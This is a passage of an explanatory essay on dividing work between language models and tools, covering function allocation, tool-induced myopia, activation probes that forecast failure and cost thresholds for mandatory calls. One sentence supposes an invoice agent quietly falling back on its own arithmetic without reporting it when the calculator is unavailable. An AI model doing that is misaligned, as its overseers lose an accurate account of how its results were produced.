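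This applies to a model with a calculator, which still has to choose the tool, write the expression and read the result. For example, the contract may give the rate as "86,50", with the decimal comma common in Europe. A model doing its own arithmetic may interpret this correctly. If it instead copies the comma into a calculator that ignores commas, the calculator will correctly multiply 37 by 8,650 and return 320,050, making the invoice a hundred times higher than the right amount of 3,200.50.

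A simple calculation shows how much these new subtasks matter. Assume that the model has already found the right hours and rate, which it must do with or without the tool. Let *a* be the chance that it then multiplies them correctly by itself. Let *w* be the chance that it writes a correct calculator request, and *r* the chance that it reads and uses the result correctly. If the calculator never makes a mistake, and the model's own mistakes never cancel out, using it improves accuracy only when

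*w* × *r* > *a*

Suppose a model multiplies correctly 97% of the time by itself. When it uses a calculator, it writes the request correctly 98% of the time and uses the result correctly 99.5% of the time. Even if the calculator is perfect, the model's accuracy with it is 0.98 × 0.995, or about 97.5%, so errors fall from 3% to 2.5%. If the model writes only 96% of its requests correctly, accuracy with the calculator drops to 95.5%, below the 97% it achieves alone. These figures are invented, and a capable model may do much better at all three steps. But they show that knowing how often the model multiplies correctly by itself is not enough to decide whether it should use the calculator, even before considering cost.

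The same is true of knowing the method behind *a*. A mechanistic account of multiplication may predict which products the model will get wrong, but it gives no information about *w* or *r*, because writing a request and reading a result depend on other computations in the network. Those computations would need their own evidence. The addition studies by Wen and colleagues and by Lindsey and colleagues were not designed to test how a model writes requests or reads results.

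A deployer can often remove the new subtasks instead of studying them, by using ordinary code to multiply any hours and rates already in the billing software. This fits a rule in the Fitts report that whoever is best informed and close to the source of the information should make the decisions.

### Tools and the quality of reasoning

A tool can also affect the part of a task that stays with the model. In *From Proof to Program* (2025), Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested whether models reason less well when they can run code. Their employer, Megagon Labs, reports that the computational linguistics conference ACL 2026 accepted the study.

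They collected 1,679 competition-level mathematics problems for which a language model judged Python code useful but not sufficient. They used 1,000 of these to test seven commercial models with and without a code interpreter. Besides checking final answers, they measured how many steps of a reference solution were missing from each model's solution. They also had GPT-5 compare each model's two solutions and choose the one with fewer reasoning errors. For these measures of reasoning, they used only problems with a correct final answer.

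| Model | Right answers, no tool → tool | Reference steps missing, no tool → tool | Comparisons won by the tool solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% → 28.7% | 45.7% → 49.9% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% → 27.0% | 48.1% → 49.9% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% → 64.4% | 45.5% → 47.6% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% → 71.9% | 38.8% → 43.8% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% → 25.1% | 54.2% → 56.6% | 47.3% |
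| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% → 45.7% | 40.2% → 40.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% → 40.5% | 50.9% → 52.8% | 58.6% |

When models could run code, their average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%, but every model left out more of the reference steps. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this problem tool-induced myopia. A model with the tool tends to narrow its reasoning to what code can compute. For example, when asked for the smallest possible value of an expression, it may try thousands of cases and report the smallest result. That answer can be right, but the model has not shown that nothing smaller exists.

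With the tool, arithmetic errors became less common, but logical errors, unsupported assumptions and unsuitable strategies became more common in nearly all cases. Dekker and Woods would expect this pattern, since the tool fixed one weakness and changed the rest of the work. The researchers also read 10 high-risk solutions from each model and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. They chose these solutions because automatic measures suggested poor reasoning, so the figure does not describe tool use in general.

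The results are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports an accuracy gain of up to 19.3 percentage points and says that solutions without tools won up to 41.5% more often, but these figures come from different models. The accuracy gain is from o4-mini, whose solutions with the tool won slightly more than half of the comparisons. The 41.5% figure is from GPT-4.1-mini, whose accuracy fell. The two models that gained most in accuracy, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, were the only ones whose tool solutions won more often than they lost, so the comparison provides no evidence that those models traded reasoning for accuracy.

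The number of missing steps is also an imperfect measure, because a valid solution may use different steps from the reference. Solutions written without the tool did better on average on problems where the model with the tool made more calls, but harder problems may need more calls. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that tools change how models write their solutions, and weaker evidence that tool calls make the reasoning worse.

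Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. In one, they instructed the model to treat code only as a source of hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred these solutions to the ordinary tool solutions in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. In the other, they trained the model further on pairs of solutions with the same answer, one well argued and the other too dependent on code. The retrained model won 58.2% of comparisons and kept its accuracy, at 27.6%.

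For an invoice total, the consultancy needs only the answer, so a calculator that makes the working less complete does no harm. Less complete working would matter for a task where someone has to check the argument, such as a tax opinion. The study also measured the models' written reasoning, which may not match their internal method, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's schoolbook account of 36 + 59 showed. The results therefore don't show whether the tool changed the models' internal computation. All seven models are older than the leading models of late 2026.

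### Theory or practical method

In 1993, Robert Fuld criticized function allocation from a designer's point of view, calling it a problematic and frustrating way to do practical design, based on personal experience. In *The Future of Function Allocation* (1996), Hancock and Scallen were less surprised by this attack than by the lack of any response from the field, whose textbooks still championed the method. In 2000, Fuld concluded that function allocation was a useful theory but not a practical method.

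De Winter and Dodou use this distinction to defend the Fitts list. They argue that scientific theories should explain and predict, and that the list explains how designers have in fact divided work. It is also simple, easy to understand and applicable to many kinds of system. More detailed methods usually apply more narrowly. One, for example, uses the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road to calculate how long a car should wait between messages to the driver. It gives precise answers but may not work outside the laboratory.

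This defense justifies the list as a rough description of past decisions, but a deployer needs help with the next decision. De Winter and Dodou also find it plausible that a function should go to the machine if the machine performs it better. Dekker and Woods dispute this principle because performing one function better does not guarantee a better overall result.

Researchers have disagreed about whether any method could do more. *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998) summarizes a public debate on the motion that nobody could ever divide such work rationally. Harold Van Cott and Richard Pew spoke for the motion, and David Woods and Peter Hancock against it. If Woods believed the side he argued, then his later attack on lists with Dekker was not an attack on rational design.

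Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed methods published since 1983 for allocating functions between people and machines in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025). They found that many were qualitative and descriptive. They also suggested that the Fitts list may have no role in future decisions, because machines now match or exceed people at some tasks once thought uniquely human. Proposed licensing rules would still require companies to document how they allocate safety functions.

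Dickerson and colleagues also describe an option missing from the Fitts list, which is to design the plant so that neither a person nor a machine has to perform the function. In large light-water reactors, for example, the nuclear reaction slows as the temperature rises. Similarly, the consultancy could charge a fixed fee, so there would be no hours to multiply.

Designers can sometimes test the possible allocations. In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) had 26 people work with a robot arm on a simulated blending task, in which they removed damage from a surface by pressing a tool against it. Each person tried all four ways of dividing the positioning of the tool and the application of force between person and robot. When the person positioned the tool and the robot applied the force, as the Fitts list would suggest, they did less damage by pressing in the wrong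 place than when the roles were reversed. Participants also found this arrangement less frustrating and less physically demanding. The experiment supports the list for one physical task but provides little evidence about intellectual work.

Fuld's objection is easier to overcome when the work is divided between models and tools. Air traffic planners could not rebuild a control center several times to compare designs, but the consultancy can run last year's invoices through its agent with and without a calculator. This comparison tests the multiplication and all the new subtasks together. A list or a mechanistic finding can suggest which arrangements and invoices to test, and is more important when the firm can't get realistic test cases.

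Some researchers now want to drop the term "functional allocation." In *Can't we pretty please retire the phrase functional allocation?*, Rayo (2026) asked colleagues in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, to speak of "jointness" instead. Rayo argues that AI developers have taken the older vocabulary too literally, treating a level of automation as a goal and as a description of how well a system performs, when it describes only the most the machine could do. Rayo also wants designs to specify how a system moves between different divisions of work.

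Lintern's earlier warning against abandoning the idea is a natural reply, and the studies in nuclear power and robotics show that researchers still find it useful. A consultancy can keep the term and still act on Rayo's point about moving between arrangements. For instance, if the calculator is unavailable, the agent might go back to doing its own arithmetic without reporting it. The firm should therefore also test the agent with the calculator switched off, because a test with a working calculator would not show how often this leads to a wrong invoice.

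### A list for models and tools

A rough starting point is still useful. The list below imitates the 1951 list, but also notes which part of each entry still holds after the criticisms.

| Function | Usually better | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a request in ordinary language | Model | Holds for now |
| Making sense of messy or inconsistent records | Model | Holds for now, but needs testing on the deployer's own records |
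| Deciding which procedure fits an unusual case | Model | Holds until someone can write down the rule |
| Recalling common facts that rarely change | Model | Depends on the model and the fact |
| Calculating exactly | Tool | Holds if the inputs are right and the model uses the result correctly |
| Giving the same answer to the same request | Tool | Holds for calculators but not for all tools |
| Supplying current or private information | Tool | Holds, although the information may be wrong |
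| Acting outside the conversation | Tool | Holds, because the model can only produce text |
| Applying a fixed rule every time | Tool | Holds if the harness applies it without waiting for the model |

The entries on private information and outside actions hold up best because they do not depend on the model's skill, so neither accuracy scores nor mechanistic evidence could change them.

The entry on exact calculation holds only conditionally. A calculator multiplies better than a model, but giving an agent a calculator may not improve the agent as a whole, as the figures for *w* and *r* showed. With a code interpreter, the model also has to write the program, and the interpreter can run a program correctly even when the program itself is wrong.

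The entry on consistency isn't true of all tools, since a search engine may return different pages for the same query tomorrow. Tools differ so much that a deployer should write a separate entry for each one.

Fitts's paradox applies most clearly to unusual cases. Once an accountant can state the rule for choosing between two tax rates, a programmer can put it in a tool, and the model only needs to supply the facts. The model's side of the list will therefore lose entries as people learn to write down more procedures. It may also gain entries as models improve, so the list needs a date and a model name.

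Mechanistic evidence could help most with the entries on recall, messy records and unusual cases, where the decision depends on how well a particular model does the work, which may vary from one input to another. For calculation, evidence about the model's arithmetic matters mainly when a calculator is unavailable, or too slow or expensive to call every time.

### Skills that only people can lose

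Unlike a person, a deployed model doesn't lose skill by relying on a tool, because its weights stay fixed while it works. The pilot in the Fitts report gets worse at manual flying by relying on the autopilot, but a model multiplies as well on its own after ten thousand calculator calls as it did before. A developer's update could change that ability, but the cause would be the new training, not the firm's use of the calculator.

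However, the person who oversees the agent can lose skills. A bookkeeper who used to calculate every invoice and now only approves them may become slower to notice that a total looks too high or that a client's rate is out of date. Dekker and Woods's criticism applies here in its original form, because handing the calculations to an agent changes the bookkeeper's job as well as the agent's.

Better tools can make this problem worse. If the firm sends 20 invoices a week and one in 100 is wrong, the bookkeeper will see a wrong invoice about every five weeks. If a calculator reduces the error rate to one in 1,000, the interval grows to almost a year. The firm is better off with fewer errors, but the bookkeeper gets little practice at finding them and has little reason to expect one.

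The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in 1983. As Hollnagel and Dekker recount, designers introduce automation because it is more reliable or cheaper than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it works. They also leave the operator the tasks nobody knew how to automate, often without adequate support. For the consultancy, these would be the invoices with contradictory records or an unclear tax rate, which require the most knowledge of invoicing.

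The recommendations in the Fitts report are a sensible response. Code in the harness should recalculate each total and compare the tax rate with the current table, because repetition does not make a program less accurate. The bookkeeper's job should also include regular active work, so the firm could have the bookkeeper prepare a few invoices each week without seeing the agent's version. This would keep the bookkeeper in practice, and comparing the two versions would give the firm a regular check on the agent's accuracy.

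## Internal signals that a model needs a tool

The consultancy could require the calculator only when its model would multiply incorrectly without it. To do that, it needs a signal that predicts the error before the model answers. Several research teams have found signals in models' activations that predict failure well in open models of up to 70 billion parameters, although being able to predict a failure doesn't mean knowing how the model works.

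### Two definitions of tool necessity

Many researchers treat the need for a tool as a fixed property of the question. An annotator or a strong language model labels each question once, and the label applies to every model. This works for clear cases, since every model needs a tool to get today's weather and none needs one to paraphrase a paragraph.

Whether a question needs a tool depends on the model, since one model may get 37 × 86.50 right every time and another may not. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) ask a model the same question ten times without tools, with some randomness in its answers. They define the model as needing a tool for that question if it gets at least one answer wrong. By this test, Qwen3-8B needed a calculator for 14% of 4,000 arithmetic questions, and Llama-3.2-3B for 52% of them.

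These labels depend partly on luck. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of failing at least once in ten runs. Ten correct answers in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 26%. More runs make the test stricter. When Cheng and colleagues raised the number of runs from 5 to 15, the share of arithmetic questions labeled as needing a tool rose from 26% to 35%, averaged over four models.

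### Forecasting failure before the model answers

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a benchmark called When2Tool to test whether models call tools when they need them. It has 18 environments, each with working tools, divided equally among three kinds of necessity:

- **Scale.** The model understands the operation, but the numbers may be too large. The tasks range from 20 + 20 to products of eleven- and twelve-digit numbers.
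- **Knowledge.** The model may not have learned the fact. The tasks range from the capital of France to the date of the "Accord of Velmorath", which the researchers invented.
- **Execution.** The model knows the rules but may slip when it has to follow many steps, for example when predicting what a program will print.

Three of the environments require a chain of three calls, each using the result of the one before. Every environment has easy, medium and hard tasks, with 1,080 tasks for training and 2,700 for testing. Without tools, the six models averaged 69% on easy tasks, 54% on medium ones and 16% on hard ones.

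With tools available, the models called them too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. The researchers first tried instructions. Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" had little effect. Telling them that tools were expensive and that they should use them sparingly reduced calls, but it also reduced them on hard tasks, where accuracy fell by an average of 11 points. Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool helped some Qwen models on easy tasks but badly hurt the Llama models, which described calls without making valid ones. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

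Sun and colleagues then trained a probe for each model to predict from its activations which tasks it would fail. They ran the model without tools on 900 training tasks and marked each answer right or wrong. For each task, they recorded the activations from every layer at the last position of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They then tested the probe on 2,250 new tasks from the 15 single-step environments.

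The probes for the six models had AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve) between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives two failures scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The failure has the higher score in five of the six possible failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

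The researchers used the forecast to choose a sentence, which they inserted at the start of the model's reply. If the probe's score was below a threshold, the sentence was "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it was "I need to use a tool for this question." They call this method Probe&Prefill. The table gives the results at a threshold of 0.5.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Accuracy, default → Probe&Prefill | Tool calls, default → Probe&Prefill |
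|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 88.2% → 88.3% | 2,709 → 2,128 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.948 | 89.2% → 88.5% | 2,118 → 1,309 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.957 | 93.7% → 92.4% | 2,211 → 1,227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.952 | 94.1% → 90.1% | 2,404 → 1,155 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | 79.5% → 69.7% | 3,708 → 2,381 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 83.1% → 88.3% | 4,377 → 2,871 |

On average, the models made 38% fewer calls and lost 1.7 points of accuracy, but Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points and Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2. The Llama models often ignored the opening sentence, so their results depend on both the quality of the forecast and how they responded to that sentence.

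The probe also did better than asking the model. On Qwen3-4B, the researchers replaced the probe's score with the probability that the model would answer "no" when asked if it could solve the task without tools. At about 0.76 tool calls per task, accuracy was 87.1% with this score and 90.4% with the probe.

A probe with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the invoice agent gets 100 of 10,000 multiplications wrong, and a probe flags 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, for an AUROC of roughly 0.96. It would flag 90 errors and 990 correct answers, so only one alarm in twelve would be correct. The false alarms would matter little if each one triggered a calculator call, but a bookkeeper who had to check every flagged invoice would soon stop trusting the alarms.

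The forecasts also became less accurate on new kinds of questions. When Sun and colleagues applied the Qwen3-4B probe to six sets of open-ended factual questions without retraining it, its AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80.

### The gap between needing a tool and calling one

Cheng and colleagues compared whether each model needed a tool with what it did when given one. They gave four models a calculator for the 4,000 arithmetic questions and a search tool for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. The table shows the two kinds of mismatch as percentages of all questions.

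| Model | Arithmetic: needed, not called | Arithmetic: called, not needed | Arithmetic: total | Facts: needed, not called | Facts: called, not needed | Facts: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% | 17.9% | 13.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 18.7% | 23.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% | 15.9% | 14.9% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% | 20.1% | 12.7% | 32.8% |

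The totals combine mismatches with very different consequences. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B had a higher total than Llama-3.1-8B, but most of its mismatches were unnecessary calculator calls, which waste a little time. Llama-3.1-8B failed to call the calculator on 74% of the questions for which it needed one, compared with 24% for Qwen3-8B. A firm that needed correct invoices would much prefer Qwen3-8B.

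The researchers then trained two probes on each model's activations. One predicted whether the model needed a tool, and the other whether it would call one. They scored both with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Accuracy would be misleading because a probe that always predicted "not needed" would be right 86% of the time for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic.

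For most models, the probe for need worked well on arithmetic in many of the middle and later layers. It was weaker on factual questions. In a follow-up on Llama-3.1-70B, it scored at least 0.4 at 86% of the positions tested for arithmetic, but at only 40% for factual questions. The researchers suggest this is because a long expression looks hard, while the wording of a factual question gives little sign of whether the model knows the answer. The probe for action worked well on both kinds of question.

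To find out where the mismatches arise, Cheng and colleagues treated the output of the first probe, read at the last layer, as the model's internal recognition of its need. In both models they traced this way, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the most common error was that the probe gave the right answer and the model acted against it. The researchers call this a knowing–doing gap. Many of these errors occurred even when the probe's confidence was very high. They also found that the directions in the activations for need and for action were almost perpendicular at the point where the model chooses its first word.

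These results don't establish that the model "knows" when it needs a tool. The probe learned from a list of the model's successes and failures, which the model never saw. If the activations record an expression's length, and the model tends to fail on long expressions, a probe can learn to use length to predict failure even if nothing in the network uses it that way. We would also expect two unrelated signals to have nearly perpendicular directions, since arbitrary directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Cheng and colleagues showed by intervention that the action direction affects tool calls, but they acknowledge that their evidence about need is only correlational.

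The forecast is useful under either interpretation. When the researchers used the probe to force or block the call, mismatches on new arithmetic questions fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On factual questions, they fell from 30.5% to 19.9% and from 28.7% to 15.9%, respectively. Asking the models whether they needed a tool was much less informative, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.23 on arithmetic. Asking also led Qwen3-8B to reverse its decision about calling the calculator on 49% of the arithmetic questions.

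### What makes a model call a tool

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) traced how Qwen3-8B decides whether to call a tool. The model begins its reply with a special marker when it is about to make a call. The researchers wrote 500 pairs of coding requests that differed only in the verb. They kept only pairs in which the model called the tool for one verb, such as "write", and answered in text for the other, such as "discuss".

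For 300 of the pairs, they subtracted the activations for the "discuss" version from those for the "write" version, at layer 24 and the last position of the prompt. They call the average difference the tool-call vector. On the other 200 pairs, adding it to the "discuss" requests made the model call the tool every time, and subtracting it from the "write" requests stopped every call. The same vector, rescaled, also controlled calls for web searches, database queries and emails. The vector was less reliable in long conversations with many tools. Subtracting it stopped 37% of calls, and adding it produced calls in 70% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5% of these decisions.

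The evidence suggests that "discuss" suppresses a tool call the model was already inclined to make, rather than "write" triggering one. The inclination comes largely from the part of the prompt that shows the format for tool calls. With the full prompt and a neutral request, the average probability of a call was 85%. Removing the format instructions reduced it almost to zero, and changing the request to one for analysis reduced it to 0.4%. Requests for analysis activate features that push against the tool-call vector, mostly in layers 21 to 23. Switching off the five most influential of these features raised the call rate on such requests from zero to 25.5%. This supports the explanation, but the five features account for only part of the suppression. Gong and colleagues found the same general pattern in seven models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families.

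This mechanism could help explain the mismatches on arithmetic, although the researchers did not test it there. The verb in a request is a poor guide to whether the model can do the task. If the mechanism extends to arithmetic, an agent might use a calculator for a multiplication when asked to "calculate the total" of an invoice, but skip it for the same multiplication when asked to "explain the total".

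Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, also found an inclination to call. They studied six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on When2Call, the benchmark that Li and Li used to study corrections. The models made a call in 92% to 99% of the cases that required one, but held back in only 2% to 42% of the cases that did not. The researchers identified features associated with calling and with asking the user for more information, and let *m* be the average activation of the first group minus that of the second. They then fitted the formula

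*P*(call) = σ(β*m* + β₀)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If only the balance of features mattered, β₀ would be zero and the model would be undecided at *m* = 0. Instead, Qwen3.5-4B had an 89% chance of making a call at that point, and the other five models also leaned toward calling. Cancelling the offset raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on cases that needed no call from 38% to 55%, while its accuracy on cases that needed one fell from 96% to 92%. It did not improve overall accuracy in either Gemma model.

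These results and those of Cheng and colleagues, whose Llama models made too few calls on arithmetic, can both hold because the two studies count different calls as unnecessary. In When2Call, a call is usually wrong because the user left out a detail or no suitable tool exists. On the arithmetic questions, a call is unnecessary when the model can do the sum itself. A model can call tools too often in the first situation and too rarely in the second.

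### Signals with readable labels

A probe that combines thousands of activations gives a score but no reason for it. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), two analysts at Barclays, tried to make the score easier to audit by training probes on features from sparse autoencoders instead of on the activations themselves. One probe predicts whether the next step of an agent's task requires a tool. A second estimates how risky the action is, rating a lookup as low risk and sending an email as high risk.

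Their definition of need is fixed. A step needs a tool if the reference solution in the training data, a set of agent tasks published by NVIDIA, uses one at that point. The probe for need made these predictions on new steps:

| Model | Tool needed, predicted | Tool needed, missed | No tool needed, predicted | No tool needed, false alert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 760 | 267 | 741 | 225 | 75.3% |
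| Gemma 3 27B | 691 | 236 | 610 | 284 | 71.4% |

Probes trained directly on the activations were more accurate than the readable version, at about 82% for GPT-OSS and 81% for Gemma. Tatsat and Shater accept the lower accuracy because they think an auditor needs to see which features led to a warning. On 760 held-out tasks, GPT-OSS missed 34% of the steps that required a tool, and the probe flagged about three quarters of those misses.

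The labels of the most important features suggest what the probe responds to. Four of GPT-OSS's top five concern numbers, mathematical expressions or measurements, and the fifth concerns legal and formal language. These features describe the text of the request, and a request full of numbers often needs a tool. The labels don't show how GPT-OSS would do the calculation or whether it would succeed.

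To test the features' importance, the researchers removed them from the probe's input. Removing the top ten changed 4 of 10 predictions for GPT-OSS, but for Gemma, removing even the top 200 changed only 1 of 10. The experiment was very small and tested only the probe. The researchers did not change the model's activations while it was running, so the results do not show that these features cause the model to call a tool.

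### Whether surface cues would do as well

If a probe mainly detects long numbers, a rule that counts digits would work as well and could also be used with closed models. A fair test is to train a classifier on the text of the same questions and check whether the activations predict failure better than the text does. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues report this comparison.

In When2Tool, Qwen3-4B without tools got 74.4% of the easy tasks right, 61.2% of the medium ones and 20.4% of the hard ones. As a rough estimate from these figures, a classifier that knew only each task's level, and ranked hard above medium and medium above easy, would have an AUROC of about 0.74, well below the probe's 0.948. But a task's wording also shows which environment it comes from, and a model is more likely to know the capital of France than the output of an encryption-like function, even if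 both tasks count as easy. A text classifier could learn such differences too, so the probe's advantage over one could be much smaller than the gap between 0.74 and 0.948.

Sun and colleagues trained a second probe to separate easy tasks from hard ones, regardless of how the model had performed on them. At one threshold, the second probe led to 82.2% accuracy with 0.469 calls per task, while the original led to 84.8% with 0.456. At other thresholds, the two were harder to compare. The researchers say the experiment does not establish that the original probe is independent of surface cues.

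Studies of other tasks do include text baselines. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) predicted models' success on mathematics and coding problems from their activations, the length of the question, and its words, with more weight on rare words. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.84 from activations, 0.64 from words and 0.61 from length. Activations usually gave the best predictions, but when the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B gave a single answer to each problem, length scored 0.73 and the same type of activation probe scored 0.68.

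The results for GPT-OSS-20B are especially relevant to newer models, which often reason at length before answering. When the model's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The probe reads the activations before the reasoning starts, so it can't detect mistakes that the model will make or correct while reasoning. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, which suggests that some of the information was present in a form that the simpler probe could not use.

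In some studies, the activations had no clear advantage. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same layers several times. In one comparison, the properties of the question and the probabilities the model gave to its own words predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.681, compared with 0.683 for the activations. Combining them gave 0.734, but the confidence interval for the improvement included zero. The activations were more useful for comparing two answers to the same question, where the question can't explain the difference. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) found that activations were about as good as hand-designed descriptions of a problem for choosing an algorithm.

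Activations can contain more information than the individual words in a request. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four open models to classify whether a request needs outside information, needs processing, or changes something in the world. They also wrote 220 requests with misleading words. In one, the user says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many the report lists. The word "current" suggests a live database, but the answer is in the request. On these requests, the probes were 20 to 24 percentage points more accurate than the best text classifier. This is good evidence that the probes respond to meaning, but the study used a fixed definition of need, so it doesn't show that they detect what a particular model can't do.

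Length is also only one possible surface cue. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of algebra problems, attributes failures on long expressions mainly to their nested operations and chains of steps. The models it tested added even large numbers well, so a rule that sent every long addition to a calculator would have made many unnecessary calls. A program could count the nested operations instead, because the expression contains everything that makes the calculation hard.

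By contrast, the text of a factual question doesn't show whether a model learned the answer, so activations could add more information. But Cheng and colleagues found their probes weakest on facts. For invoice arithmetic, the consultancy should start with a simple rule and use a probe only if it catches errors that the rule misses.

### Forecasting a failure and knowing the method

The probes for failure are trained on a list of right and wrong answers, so they predict whether a model will answer each question correctly. But reading a model's activations does not by itself provide evidence about its method. Suppose the consultancy's two equally accurate models, which multiply by different methods, fail on the same questions. Their probes would be trained on identical lists, and both could predict the failures well without revealing that the methods differ.

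The tool-call vector has the opposite limitation. Interventions support the view that it is part of a real mechanism, but that mechanism determines whether the model makes a call. Understanding that decision completely would not explain how the model multiplies.

A signal based on method would track a quantity that the model uses to reach its answer. For long additions in Qwen3-4B, this could be the model's estimate of the carry potential, with an alarm when the estimate is close to a whole number. For two-digit sums in Claude 3.5 Haiku, it could be the rough estimate of the total. Researchers would train a probe to read the quantity and derive the warning from their account of the method rather than from a list of past failures. They could then predict errors on kinds of sums the model had never been tested on, provided it used the same method for them.

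An ordinary failure probe might pick up such a quantity even if no one designed it to. Researchers could test this by comparing problems that look alike, such as 123 + 392 + 136 and 148 + 293 + 158, of which only the second has a carry potential close to a threshold. If a probe scored the second kind of sum higher across many such pairs, it would be responding to something connected with carrying. Researchers could then shift the model's estimate of the carry potential away from the threshold and see whether the model made fewer errors.

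For addition, the experiment would have more scientific than practical value, because a harness that can calculate the carry potential can also calculate the sum. A method-based signal would be more useful where the deployer doesn't yet know which tool would help. For Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes about months, a failure probe could only predict that the answer will be wrong, while a signal that showed the correct sum inside the model would indicate that a calendar tool would help.

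The tax line of the invoice is a harder case because no program can choose the rate for every unusual service. A method-based signal might show whether the features for the type of service influence the rate the model picks, or whether the model would have given the country's standard rate for any service. None of these studies of tool use tested such a signal or examined the internals of a leading commercial model of late 2026.

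## When tool use should be mandatory

The consultancy can decide when to require a tool without a signal from inside the model. It needs estimates of four numbers: the model's error rate on the subtask when it works alone (*p*), its error rate when it uses the tool (*q*), the loss from an error (*L*) and the cost of a call (*c*). Errors cost *pL* per subtask on average without the tool and *qL* with it, so the tool is worth using when

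(*p* − *q*)*L* > *c*

The error rate *q* covers everything that can go wrong on the tool's route, including wrong arguments, a faulty tool and a misread result.

Suppose a wrong invoice costs the firm €40 in corrections and lost goodwill, and a calculator call costs a tenth of a cent in computing and delay. If a model gets 3% of its multiplications wrong alone and 2.5% wrong with the calculator, each call saves an average of 0.005 × €40, or 20 cents, which is 200 times its cost. But if the model writes its requests so badly that *q*, its error rate with the calculator, rises to 4.5%, using the calculator loses money even if calls are free.

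Dividing by *L* turns the rule into a threshold for the model's own error rate:

*p* > *q* + *c*/*L*

For the calculator, *c*/*L* is 0.0025%, which is small enough to ignore. The ratio is also negligible for any subtask where a call is cheap or an error is very expensive. In those cases the firm only has to find out which route produces fewer errors.

The rule treats all errors as equally serious, but sometimes they aren't. A carrying mistake that turns 66.97 into 67.97 looks plausible and may reach the client, while a misread decimal comma that makes the total a hundred times too high is easier to notice. If a firm knows its errors differ in this way, it can use a separate loss for each route. It should also account for the less obvious drawbacks of a call, such as maintaining the tool or sending client data to an outside service.

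### How a known weakness changes the decision

For the tax line, the firm could use a commercial service that charges 50 cents per lookup and leads to a wrong rate 0.5% of the time. In the firm's test, the model recalled the wrong rate 1% of the time. At €40 per error, a lookup would save an average of 20 cents (0.005 × €40), which is less than its fee, so the firm lets the model rely on memory.

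Now suppose researchers find that the type of service has little influence on the rate the model picks, and that it tends to give the country's standard rate. The firm's test contained almost nothing but standard-rate services. When the firm tries the model on services with special rates, 30% of its answers are wrong, and a tenth of the firm's real invoices are for services like these. The error rate in deployment is then

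*p* = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%

The lookup now saves 0.034 × €40, or €1.36, for the same 50 cents, so the firm should require it.

The 30% still came from an ordinary test, but the firm used the mechanistic finding to choose which services to test. The finding changed the decision because it led the firm to raise its estimate of *p* above the threshold of 0.5% + 0.50/40, or 1.75%. A finding that raised the estimated multiplication error rate from 3% to 6% would change nothing, because 3% already justifies the calculator. The firm should therefore work out the threshold before it pays anyone to study the model. Research on the internal method is most useful when the measured error rate is just below the threshold and the test may have missed some kinds of input.

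### When a tool makes answers worse

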